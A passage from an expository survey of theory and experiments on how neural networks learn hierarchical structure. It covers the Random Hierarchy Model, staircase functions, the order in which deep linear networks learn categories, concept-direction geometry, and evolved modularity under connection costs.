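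However, all the levels appeared at about the same training set size, rather than one after another as the set grew. The formula suggests a reason. In the smaller example above, once a learner has merged the lowest pairs, the remaining task has only two levels and needs about 8 × 4² = 128 training examples, and the last level needs about 32. A training set large enough for the lowest level is therefore more than large enough for the rest. "Level by level" describes how each layer builds on the one below, which is different from the claim that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

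The swap test requires a list of synonyms. The experimenter has one for the RHM, but nobody has a complete list for photographs or English sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest trying the test on language models with ordinary synonyms. They also roughly check the formula against CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, the formula predicts between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support because L and m are guesses and the range is wide.

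### Removing the trace

In the most telling experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules for which every group, at every level, occurs equally often in all classes. The strings still come from a tree of rules and still determine the label, but no group on its own is evidence about the label, so counting cannot separate synonyms from other groups. With two symbols, two rules and two classes, this version of the model is the parity function.

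Deep convolutional networks failed to learn the task when parts of the strings were uncorrelated with the labels, even though their architecture still matched the tree. Their test error stayed close to that of random guessing even after they had trained on more than 90% of all the strings, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network finds whatever hierarchy its data contain, because only the correlation between parts and labels was missing.

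Such correlations can also come from sources other than labels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments that trained diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, on RHM strings. With a moderate amount of data, the models produced strings that obeyed the low-level rules but did not fit together as a whole. Learning all the rules took about m^(L+1) examples. For two-level data, this closely matched the number needed by an algorithm that groups synonyms by their correlations. As the training set grew, the models learned the low-level rules first, unlike in classification.

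The result does not seem to depend on one training method or on perfectly regular trees. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) reports that the hierarchy was also learned from about m^L examples by a version of CLAPP, a model that learns without passing error signals backwards through all its layers. Other researchers have derived the number of examples needed for trees with irregular branching.

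### A proof for deep networks

The signal-and-noise argument is heuristic, and the one-step calculation covers only a single group. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved a result for the whole hierarchy in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that gradient descent can train an L-layer convolutional network on an L-level RHM with about m^L examples, ignoring slower-growing factors. The number of steps and the network width are polynomial in m^L.

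The method trains one layer at a time, from the input upwards. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group at its level, without the later layers. This prediction is bound to be poor, since one pair out of four carries little information about the class. But the best prediction for a group is the list of class probabilities given that group, which is the same for synonyms and different for other groups. The layer's output can therefore stand in for the hidden symbol, although the network is never given the symbol itself. A fixed random transformation then moves the outputs for different symbols further apart, and the next layer is trained on the result.

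Ren and colleagues extract three general conditions from the proof:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts. Otherwise the lowest layer has nothing to learn from while the higher ones are untrained.
- The signal that reaches each layer is clean, meaning that a layer trained on the label does not overfit to matters that belong to higher levels. In the RHM, once the first group is known, the remaining variation in how the lower layers represent it is independent of the label.
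- The lower-level features are weakly identifiable. The layer need not recover the hidden symbols exactly, but fitting the label must produce features that later layers can use in their place.

For the RHM, the first and third conditions amount to a minimum gap between the class probabilities of groups that are not synonyms. The gap must be at least about m^(−L/2) at the lowest level and larger at higher levels. Ren and colleagues prove that randomly drawn rules satisfy this requirement with high probability when m, s and v grow roughly like the logarithm of the string's length. They also show that errors do not accumulate from layer to layer, because the accuracy needed at one level depends only logarithmically on the accuracy wanted at the next.

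The theorem proves only the deep half of the conjecture. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data still rests on heuristics and small experiments. The network is also given the group size s, so it does not have to learn the boundaries between groups. The theorem relies on layerwise training, which turns a hard optimization problem into a series of easy ones, each with a single best solution, whereas practitioners train all layers at once. Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training also works, but the theorem does not explain why. Ren and colleagues present the three conditions as sufficient but do not claim that they are necessary.

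### Hierarchical functions that resist learning

Ren and colleagues cite lower bounds from *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) as a warning about what happens without the first condition. The paper considers functions that combine separate groups of inputs, then combine the results, and so on for many levels. The inputs are independent of each other. Li and Mossel examine how a little noise in every input affects the output.

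Let ρ be the correlation between each input and its noisy copy, and let ε be the share of a component's variation that no linear function of its inputs can explain. For functions of bits, one level reduces the correlation to at most

(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

Repeating this over the levels makes the correlation shrink exponentially with depth. One example is a function that takes the majority of three bits, then the majority of three such results, and so on. If each bit's clean and noisy values have correlation ρ, the clean and noisy outputs of a single majority have correlation ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. When noise redraws each bit with probability 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the output correlation is 0.86 after one level, 0.55 after five and 0.17 after ten. For the parity of 243 bits, the number that five levels of majorities take as input, the correlation is only 0.9²⁴³, which is less than one in a hundred billion.

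Sensitivity to noise matters for learning because a very sensitive function has almost no correlation with any simple function of its inputs, and simple functions are what a learner can detect early. Li and Mossel use this to derive lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which obtain information about the data only through approximate averages. When the depth grows like the logarithm of the number of inputs n, the resources these algorithms need to learn certain classes of hierarchical functions agnostically grow faster than any fixed power of n. Agnostic learning is a demanding standard because the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class even when no function in the class fits the labels exactly.

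This standard limits what the bounds imply. With clean labels, each input bit in the repeated majority is still correlated with the output. The correlation halves at each level, reaching 1/32 after five levels, and about a thousand examples are enough to distinguish that from zero. Li and Mossel also give a bound for a noisy form of gradient descent on fully connected networks with ordinary labels, but it rules out polynomial-time learning only when every component has zero correlation with linear functions, as in parity. For other components, the bound is itself polynomial.

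The lower bounds are consistent with the proof for the RHM. The symbols in an RHM string depend on each other through the tree, and Li and Mossel place recent positive results of this type in a regime comparable to noise stability. One of their examples shows that a small change to the components can change the regime. If every component passes up the majority of its group and a copy of the group's first bit, each component is still far from linear, but the first input bit reaches the top intact, and the output keeps a constant correlation with it at any depth.

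### The staircase property

Parity is hard because it has no intermediate steps, and adding the steps makes it easy. Let each input be +1 or −1, so that parity becomes a product, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

g(x) = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The function f contains g as its last term. For random inputs, the average of f(x)·x₁ is 1, so x₁ stands out from the other inputs. The average of f(x)·x₂ is 0, so x₂ looks irrelevant on its own. But a learner that already has x₁ as a feature can multiply it by each of the other inputs, and the average of f(x)·x₁x₂ is 1. Once it has x₁x₂, it can find x₁x₂x₃ and then the last term in the same way. With g, no single input, pair or triple correlates with the output, so the learner has to find all four inputs at once.

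Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) define the general case in *The staircase property*. A function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products like those above, and it has the staircase property if every high-order product can be reached from lower-order ones along an increasing chain. Such a function is much easier to find than a parity when only a few of many inputs matter. If ten inputs out of 100 matter, a staircase takes ten searches over at most 100 candidates each, while the parity of ten unknown inputs takes a search over 17 trillion sets. Parity can be solved faster when the labels contain no errors, for example as a system of linear equations, but a learner that follows correlations cannot use such methods.

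Abbe and colleagues proved that a layerwise training method learns staircase functions in polynomial time for a class of networks with suitably regular architecture and starting weights. The network builds high-level features by greedily combining lower-level ones along its depth. Because the method updates weights in an unusual way, they also ran experiments in which they trained residual networks, a standard design, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches). These networks also learned staircase functions.

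A staircase is a different kind of hierarchy from the RHM's tree. Each feature in f contains the previous one plus a single new input, while the RHM joins separate groups of equal size. In both, learning is possible because each step becomes visible once the learner has completed the steps before it. They also suggest that how hard something is for a network to learn may depend less on how complicated the final function is than on what else the label contains, since f is the longer formula but much easier to learn.

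### Training all the layers together

The proofs for the RHM and for staircases both rely on training one layer at a time, so the levels might be learned in sequence only because the method imposes it. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) analyses a hierarchy in which all layers learn at once. In the two-level version, the input is a d × d table of random numbers. The first layer combines the numbers in each column, using the same list of hidden weights θ₁ for every column, and applies a non-linear function φ to each result. The second layer combines the d results using another list, θ₂, and applies φ again. With K levels, the table has K dimensions and there are K hidden lists. The learner's task is to recover these lists.

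In this model the trace is easy to write down. If one multiplies each table by its output and averages over many examples, the entry in row i and column j is close to

κ² · θ₁(i) · θ₂(j),

where κ is the average slope of φ for normally distributed inputs. All the hidden weights therefore show up in one simple average, provided that κ is not zero. For φ(t) = t² − 1, the positive and negative slopes cancel and this trace disappears.

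A layer's overlap is the correlation between its current weights and the hidden ones. Early in training, each layer's overlap grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other layers' overlaps. With K = 3 and d = 100, random starting weights have overlaps of about 0.1, so the growth rate is only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at first, and it increases as all three overlaps grow. Levels can therefore emerge together, each making the others easier to detect, before the lowest is fully learned.

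Bruna proves that stochastic gradient descent recovers all the weights from about d^(K−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In this case, that is 10,000 examples, each containing a million numbers. A method that analyses the averaged array directly needs about d^⌈K/2⌉ examples, which is the same number for K = 3 but fewer for deeper hierarchies.

The guarantee has conditions that ordinary training does not meet. The starting weights must fall in a favourable region with the right signs, although the chance of this does not shrink as d grows. Training must also maximize the correlation between the network's output and the target. If it instead minimizes the more usual squared error, and the hierarchy has more than two levels, an uninformative term of order 1/√d outweighs the early signal, which is of order d^(−(K−1)/2). For K = 3 and d = 100, these are 0.1 and 0.01.

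The model also supports the argument that depth helps. Under further assumptions about φ, Bruna proves that the width a shallow network needs grows as a power of d, with an exponent that rises as the permitted error shrinks. This result limits what a shallow network can represent however it is trained, so it is stronger in one way than the RHM conjecture about examples. But it applies to a different model, and the growth is polynomial in d for a fixed number of levels.

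### A general criterion

Each of these models has its own definition of a trace. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose one that applies to any labelled data. They replace the training of a network with a simpler procedure, which they derive from the early steps of layerwise gradient descent with very small starting weights. For each layer, the procedure does the following:

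1. Find the features φ of the current representation for which the average of y·φ(x)² is furthest from zero, where y is the label (shifted so that its average is zero) and φ is a weighted sum of the current activations, with weights of fixed total size. Features that correlate with the label directly can be added.
2. Keep a small number of these features and discard the rest of the representation.
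3. Combine the chosen features at random and apply a non-linear function, which gives the representation for the next layer.

Two-bit parity shows why the feature is squared. With inputs of ±1 and y = x₁x₂, neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label. But squaring the feature φ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 gives 1 + x₁x₂, so the average of y·φ² is 1. The procedure therefore finds the exclusive or of two bits, the earlier example of purely synergistic information. With three-bit parity, squaring a weighted sum of the inputs produces products of at most two of them, so the average is 0 for every such sum and the first layer has nothing to select.

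The criterion for when a feature emerges compares this average with noise, as in the RHM. On P examples, the noise is at most about

r · √(D/P),

where D is the effective number of directions still open to search and r is the typical size of the fluctuating features. A feature becomes learnable when its true average rises well above this level. Unlike the count of rules in the RHM, D can be estimated from real data.

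In this framework, depth helps when a complicated function of the input can be broken into a series of simple steps, each visible in the representation the previous step produced. Dandi and colleagues call this low-degree compositionality. They test it on an artificial task with d input numbers, √d hidden features that are quadratic in the input, and a label that depends on a quadratic combination of those features. For d = 100, a method with fixed features would need on the order of d⁴, or 100 million, examples to do better than guessing, while the layered procedure needs on the order of d^2.5, or 100,000. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell when the number of examples was around the predicted value, and the hidden features became visible at the same point.

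They also used the procedure to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. It did better than layerwise gradient descent when data and training time were limited, and individual features appeared near the predicted numbers of examples. The result matters more than another artificial task would, because nobody designed the photographs to have detectable levels. However, this is only one simple task, and the procedure imitates the early phase of layerwise training, not the full training of a modern network.

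The criterion also covers only traces that involve a feature's square. Higher powers could reveal more, but they are much harder to search for. Dandi and colleagues point out that gradient descent may overcome this limit by reusing the same data several times, since each pass changes the representation and what is left to explain. A level that leaves no trace at the start of training may therefore become detectable later.

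## The view that training tasks and learning order shape abstract concepts

Training puts little pressure on a network to learn a distinction that its task doesn't require, even if the distinction is obvious in the data. Some theorists therefore attribute abstract concepts to the outputs a network is trained to produce, and to the order in which gradient descent learns the distinctions those outputs require. For example, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) regroups the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, into eight classes such as "natural, small, outdoor". Models trained on these eight classes differ from models trained on 1,000 fine classes in which objects they represent as similar.

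The claim about order is that networks learn broad categories, such as animals and plants, before narrow ones, such as birds and fish.

### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) studies a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The network has two layers of weights and no non-linear function, so its output for the input x is W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same output but would learn to do so differently.

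Their example has four items. With seven properties, the arithmetic is easy:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Apart from a constant that only changes the unit of time, this table is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

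Σ_α s_α u_α v_αᵀ.

Each v_α places the items along one dimension, for instance with animals on one side and plants on the other. The matching u_α lists the properties that go with that dimension, and the singular value s_α measures how strong the pattern is.

The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has k₀ = 3 properties, shares k₁ = 2 with its sibling (canary with salmon, oak with rose) and shares k₂ = 1 with each item in the other branch. The squared singular values are

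- k₀ + k₁ + 2k₂ = 7 for what all four items have in common,
- k₀ + k₁ − 2k₂ = 3 for animals against plants,
- k₀ − k₁ = 1 for canary against salmon, and the same for oak against rose.

The broad split is therefore stronger than the fine ones exactly when k₁ is larger than k₂, which means that siblings share more properties than items from different branches do.

Let a be the strength that the network has given to a pattern so far. If the weights start small, it grows according to

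da/dt = (2/τ) · a · (s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. The factor a is there because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to s, so a stronger pattern pulls further and further ahead. A pattern that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its full strength after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). In a single-layer network the equation is db/dt = (s − b)/τ, and every pattern completes the same fraction of its growth at the same time. Starting the deep network at ε = 0.001 and the single-layer network at zero gives:

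| Distinction | Singular value | Time to learn (deep) | Learned at 3τ (deep) | Learned at 3τ (single layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 2.65 | 3.0τ | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 95% | 95% |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 29% | 95% |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 29% | 95% |

At 3τ, the deep network has learned that a salmon is an animal but hardly distinguishes it from a canary, so it mistakenly gives the salmon a score of 0.34 for flying. The score later returns to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who believe that worms have bones, and they prove that the single-layer network never makes them.

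They also modeled larger evolutionary trees, in which properties pass down with a small chance of changing along each branch, and again found that broader distinctions have larger singular values. All these distinctions are in the same hidden layer, so the result describes how a network arranges its stored concepts and gives no reason to expect a separate layer for each level of the hierarchy.

### When the order can change

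The learning order depends on the statistics of the properties. If a category's subgroups are so different that their similarity is negative, the category's singular value shrinks and the subgroups' singular values grow, so a network can learn the lower level first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why people in artificial learning experiments often learn middle-level categories, the equivalent of "bird", before broader or narrower ones.

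Some categories are too weak to be learned at all. Suppose that K_o of N_o items tend to have K_f of N_f properties, with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network learns the category only if

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has C = 1.26 and is learnable. One with 30 of each has C = 0.71 and disappears into the noise. Which properties the network must predict therefore affects which categories it can form.

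Transformers sometimes follow the same order. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained one for 150,000 steps on an artificial grammar with three levels of word categories. The model separated the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by 69,000 and the narrowest by 134,000. In ordinary language training, *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found a consistent order across runs. Within the first 100 steps, the models learned whether a verb takes an object. They then learned classes of verbs with related meanings and, after step 1,000, relations across relative clauses. However, models may learn more frequent patterns earlier, and the study did not separate that effect from a preference for abstractions.

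The interpretation of such curves is also disputed. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) describes work by Jian and Manning on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which two classes of verbs moved apart about 50 steps before verbs within each class did. It also describes a case with the opposite order. The paper argues that a pure exemplar model, which stores examples and has no abstract categories, can produce the abstraction-first pattern too. A class difference that appears before an item difference is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the class as an abstract category.

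### Tasks that give each concept a direction

A second group of results concerns how a network stores a concept. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) studies networks that learn several yes-or-no labels at once, such as whether a handwritten digit is odd and whether it is large. These two labels make four classes, which the hidden layer could place at the corners of a square, with parity varying along one side and size along the other, or at the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear probe can read both labels perfectly from either layout.

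In the square, the step from even to odd is the same vector for small digits as for large ones, so a probe trained on small digits also works on large ones. In the tetrahedron, the two steps are perpendicular, so the direction learned from small digits can't be reused for large ones. The parallelism score is the average cosine between such steps, which is 1 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron.

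Wang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, has a score of 1 at every global minimum of the loss under these conditions:

- The labels are the latent variables themselves, and all combinations of them are equally common.
- The inputs are uncorrelated with one another, or vary at least as strongly along the labels as in other directions.
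- The loss includes small penalties on the squared weights.
- The hidden layer has at least two units per label.

In the optimal network, the hidden units form two groups per label. For example, one group responds to odd digits and another to even digits, and both ignore size. With other non-linear functions, such as tanh, single units may mix the labels, but in very wide networks the overall layout is still a square or its higher-dimensional equivalent. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar result from experiments on recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time. After training on tasks that together covered the latent variables, these networks predicted about as well on unfamiliar kinds of input (median r² of 0.96) as on familiar ones (0.97).

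The proof describes the best possible weights, not how training would reach them, although gradient descent did reach scores near 1 in the simulations. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues show only that the solution is a local minimum. The guarantee also fails when the inputs vary too much in directions unrelated to the labels. Most importantly, the theorem explains how a network arranges the concepts it is trained to output, but not how it would discover "odd" without being trained to output it.

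### How the directions form and what weakens them

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the same quantity during training. They use two concepts, shape and colour, and define the abstraction of shape as

α = cos(red square − red circle, blue square − blue circle),

where each term is the average activation for that class. This is a narrower sense of "abstraction" than a summary that drops detail, but it has a practical meaning. If the blue classes are four standard deviations apart, a shape probe trained only on red objects makes errors on about 2% of blue ones when α = 1, on 16% when α = 0.5 and on half when α = 0.

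Only one pattern can lower α. This is the interaction, which separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a linear network with L hidden layers, Yang and colleagues derive the value at the end of training from the values for the raw inputs, α_x, and the targets, α_y:

arctanh α = (arctanh α_x + L · arctanh α_y) / (L + 1).

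With one hidden layer, the inputs and the task influence α equally. Each further layer shifts the balance towards the task. If α_x = 0 and α_y = 0.5, the final α is 0.27 with one hidden layer and 0.43 with five, and it approaches 0.5 as more are added. Adding layers therefore raises α only when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. When the starting weights are very small, α can rise close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value.

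Non-linear functions tend to reduce this alignment. Suppose that shape and colour each take the value +1 or −1, and that four hidden units compute the four sums ±shape ± colour. Before the non-linear function, changing the shape has the same effect for red and blue objects, so α = 1. After a ReLU, each combination of shape and colour activates only one unit, a different one each time, so α = 0. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, for two concepts in infinitely wide networks, applying leaky ReLU or the S-shaped function erf multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1. This does not conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, because the units Yang and colleagues study are random mixtures of the concepts, whereas each unit in Wang and colleagues' optimal ReLU network responds to one label.

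ReLU also reduces the influence of the task. Targets with no interaction guarantee a final α of 1 in a linear network, but in the ReLU networks analysed, they lead to that value only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape.

The attenuation result suggests that removing a non-linear function just before reading the activations could help find better concept directions. Yang and colleagues tried this on DINOv3, an image model, with 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. They took each of the model's 24 blocks in turn and replaced its non-linear function with one that leaves its input unchanged. The abstraction of shape stayed the same or improved in every layer.

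The experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, used 18 pairs of languages with 80 word pairs each, such as "water" and "agua". Changing the last block raised α for all 18 concepts, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242. Accuracy rose from 0.944 to 0.953 for probes trained on half of the word pairs and tested on the rest. Seventeen of the 18 probes did at least as well as before, while the one for French and Spanish fell from 0.850 to 0.838. The effect is consistent in direction, but the practical gain is small because the probes already worked well with an α of only about 0.2. The experiments also altered finished models, so they test the claim about non-linear functions but not the account of training.

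### Separate directions are not yet a hierarchy

Shape and colour do not form a hierarchy, because any shape can have any colour. The distinction between canary and salmon is hierarchical because it applies only among animals.

The four-item tree shows how much this matters. Its animal–plant direction can be measured once as canary minus oak and again as salmon minus rose. In Saxe and colleagues' network, the cosine between the two is

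(a_broad − a_fine) / (a_broad + a_fine).

The score starts at 0, reaches about 0.85 shortly after 2τ, when the network has learned much of the broad split and little of the fine ones, and then falls to 0.27, even though the network has learned the tree perfectly. Yang and colleagues' formula gives the same final value. They treat the interaction as noise, but here it is the next level of the hierarchy. The final score would be 1 only if the network dropped the finer distinctions or used one direction for both.

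A test for hierarchy should therefore check whether the direction for a broad category is perpendicular to the directions that separate its subcategories, and whether each of those is inactive outside its own branch. Wang and colleagues get partway to such a hierarchy by giving one label a larger scale than another. The classes then form a nested pattern of similarities, and training has more distinct stages. But the weaker label still divides both branches in the same way, whereas the distinction between bird and fish applies only to animals.

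In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words near each other in WordNet, a database of which concepts are kinds of which, tend to occur together in text. They prove that if this tendency is positive and falls with distance in a regular tree, the strongest patterns that separate branches are the broad ones. For a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), their fitted curve gives a strength of about 2.7 to the split between plants and animals and 1.8 to each finer split. They found this structure in word2vec, an older method that represents words as vectors, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its output words.

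Nava and Wyart point out that statistics about pairs of words are enough to produce such a geometry, so it need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their proof gives an order of strength, not of training time. Saxe and colleagues' equation would convert the order of strength into an order in training time, but only in a network that learns roughly as a deep linear network does.

### Learning in stages beyond linear networks

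A saddle point is a setting of the weights at which the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some direction. Training slows near one, which produces a plateau, and then speeds up as the weights escape. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes near a series of such points. For two-layer linear networks, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the prediction on each plateau contains only the strongest patterns in the SVD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the noise from training on small batches does not fundamentally change this.

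Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend the idea to other network designs in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A unit in their theory is a hidden neuron, an image filter or an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). They prove that a stationary point of a small network, where it would stop learning, is also a stationary point of a larger one. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. Training can therefore pass through solutions that need one effective unit, then two, and so on. "Simple" in this theory means needing few units, which is not the same as being broad.

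The cause of the learning stages depends on the network's design. In linear networks, the data produces them, because stronger patterns, those with larger singular values, grow faster. If all singular values are equal, the network learns everything at once after the first plateau. In a simplified form of attention, the starting weights also produce stages. Growth roughly follows dv/dt = v², so by the time a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1, a unit that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.08. Simulations confirmed that equal singular values removed the later plateaus in linear networks but not in this form of attention. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the network is learning a tree of categories from the top down.

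Not all networks learn in stages, either. Those with large random starting weights generally do not, and Zhang and colleagues expect the same of tanh networks, because the early solutions of these networks do not keep them on a path with few effective units. The researchers' account of training covers only two-layer networks, although many deeper networks also learned in stages in simulations. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds successive stages in an attention model. Throughout the first stage, the attention weights stay small while other weights settle into a simple pattern.

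*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully established how the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers relates to saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It also describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences, and together they produced a sudden improvement in the whole model.

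## The view that fitting data is not enough to produce clean structure

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it in different ways. Suppose a network draws a symmetric face by turning the coordinates (x, y) of each point into a colour. It can compute g(|x|, y), so that one set of weights draws both halves, or it can use one set of weights where x is negative and an unrelated set where x is positive. Both designs have the same loss because the loss depends only on the colours. But if changing a weight enlarges one eye, the other eye grows too in the first network and stays the same in the second.

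Some researchers conclude that fitting the data does not favor the first design, and that clean modules and levels require some further pressure. Wang and colleagues' theorem about parallel concept directions includes one such pressure among its conditions, a small penalty on the weights. The clearest evidence comes from simulated evolution, where an experimenter can add one pressure at a time without changing the task.

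### Goals that change but share parts

In simulated evolution, a program makes random changes to a population of networks, copies the ones that score best on a task, and repeats this for thousands of generations. A network is modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. When the task stays the same, evolution usually produces non-modular networks. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its score but make its modules less distinct.

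Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved modular networks by repeatedly changing the goal while keeping its subgoals the same. A standard task in this research uses a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. One goal is to detect whether both sides contain an object, and the other is to detect whether either side does. When goals change in this way, networks evolve a module for each subgoal, and after each change evolution quickly rewires the connections between the modules.

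Switching goals favors a network with separate left and right detectors because it only has to change how it combines their two answers. A tangled network has to rework much more, so its descendants fall behind after every switch. This advantage disappears when the goal stays constant. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations, which also gives a possible reason why changing goals can make evolution much faster.

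The effect is fragile, though. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, it appears only at some rates of change and can fail in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters in a model of gene networks with alternating targets, even when only half of the genes affected the contest.

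### A price for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the retina task but held its goal constant. In one condition they selected networks for performance alone, measured over all 256 possible patterns. In the other they also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost counted in selection only 25% of the time, so it mattered less than performance. Each condition had 50 trials of 25,000 generations.

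Their modularity score, Q, is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance, calculated for the best division of the network that the algorithm finds. A division into two equal modules with no connections between them scores 0.5.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
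| Trials with units that solve the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from additional runs that started with networks that already scored perfectly, so the networks that used fewer resources did not simply begin with an advantage.

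To see why the connection cost works, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and cost. They found perfect networks across much of this range, including many with low modularity and high cost, so selection for performance alone does not push a population away from non-modular networks. The perfect networks with the lowest cost, however, were modular. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, but replacing the cost with a random second objective did not.

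Clune and colleagues also tested a control task that cannot be split into parts, because the answer depends on whether any four of the eight pixels are on. The connection cost still raised modularity, though less than on the retina task. A network can therefore have modules that don't correspond to any part of its task, which limits what people can infer from finding them.

### From modules to levels

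In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) used a task with levels, because two modules side by side do not make a hierarchy. The network receives eight binary digits. One way to find the answer is to apply AND to each neighbouring pair, XOR (exclusive or) to each pair of results, and AND to the last two. For the input 00110111, the levels are 0101, then 11, then 1. Selection depended only on the final answer, which a network could also reach without these steps.

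Mengistu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a connection cost and 30 without. They counted an intermediate step as solved if the output of some unit, or some group of units in one layer, separated the step's yes cases from its no cases on every input. Final performance was similar in the two conditions, but the networks with a connection cost solved significantly more of the intermediate steps. The networks without one tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer.

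The networks had layers of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 1 units, which allows at most 58 connections. A network that follows the three steps needs only 22, because each unit combines two signals. Mengistu and colleagues also generated random networks without any task, and those with fewer connections tended to score higher on their measure of hierarchical wiring. Some of the effect is therefore a general property of sparse networks, so the count of solved steps is stronger evidence than the wiring score.

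Hierarchy might also have been a side effect of modularity, since the two scores were highly correlated. To test this, Mengistu and colleagues penalized connections while selecting against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than networks selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster to a new task. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity could explain some or all of the faster adaptation, since a sparse network has fewer connections to adjust. They also tested only hierarchical logic problems, so the experiments show that penalizing connections can help networks develop levels that already exist in the task.

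### The same picture from two kinds of network

The evolved networks had a few dozen connections and changed by random mutation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) ask whether gradient descent has the same weakness. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. These are fractured because the network handles one concept, such as addition, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with a single reusable mechanism for each concept.

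The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated or crossed the networks that drew them. Each network turns the position of a pixel into a colour, so a picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit also has a picture, which shows how active the unit is at each position.

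Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple as ordinary layered networks, without changing what they compute. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to copy each picture. The copy of the skull looked the same as the original.

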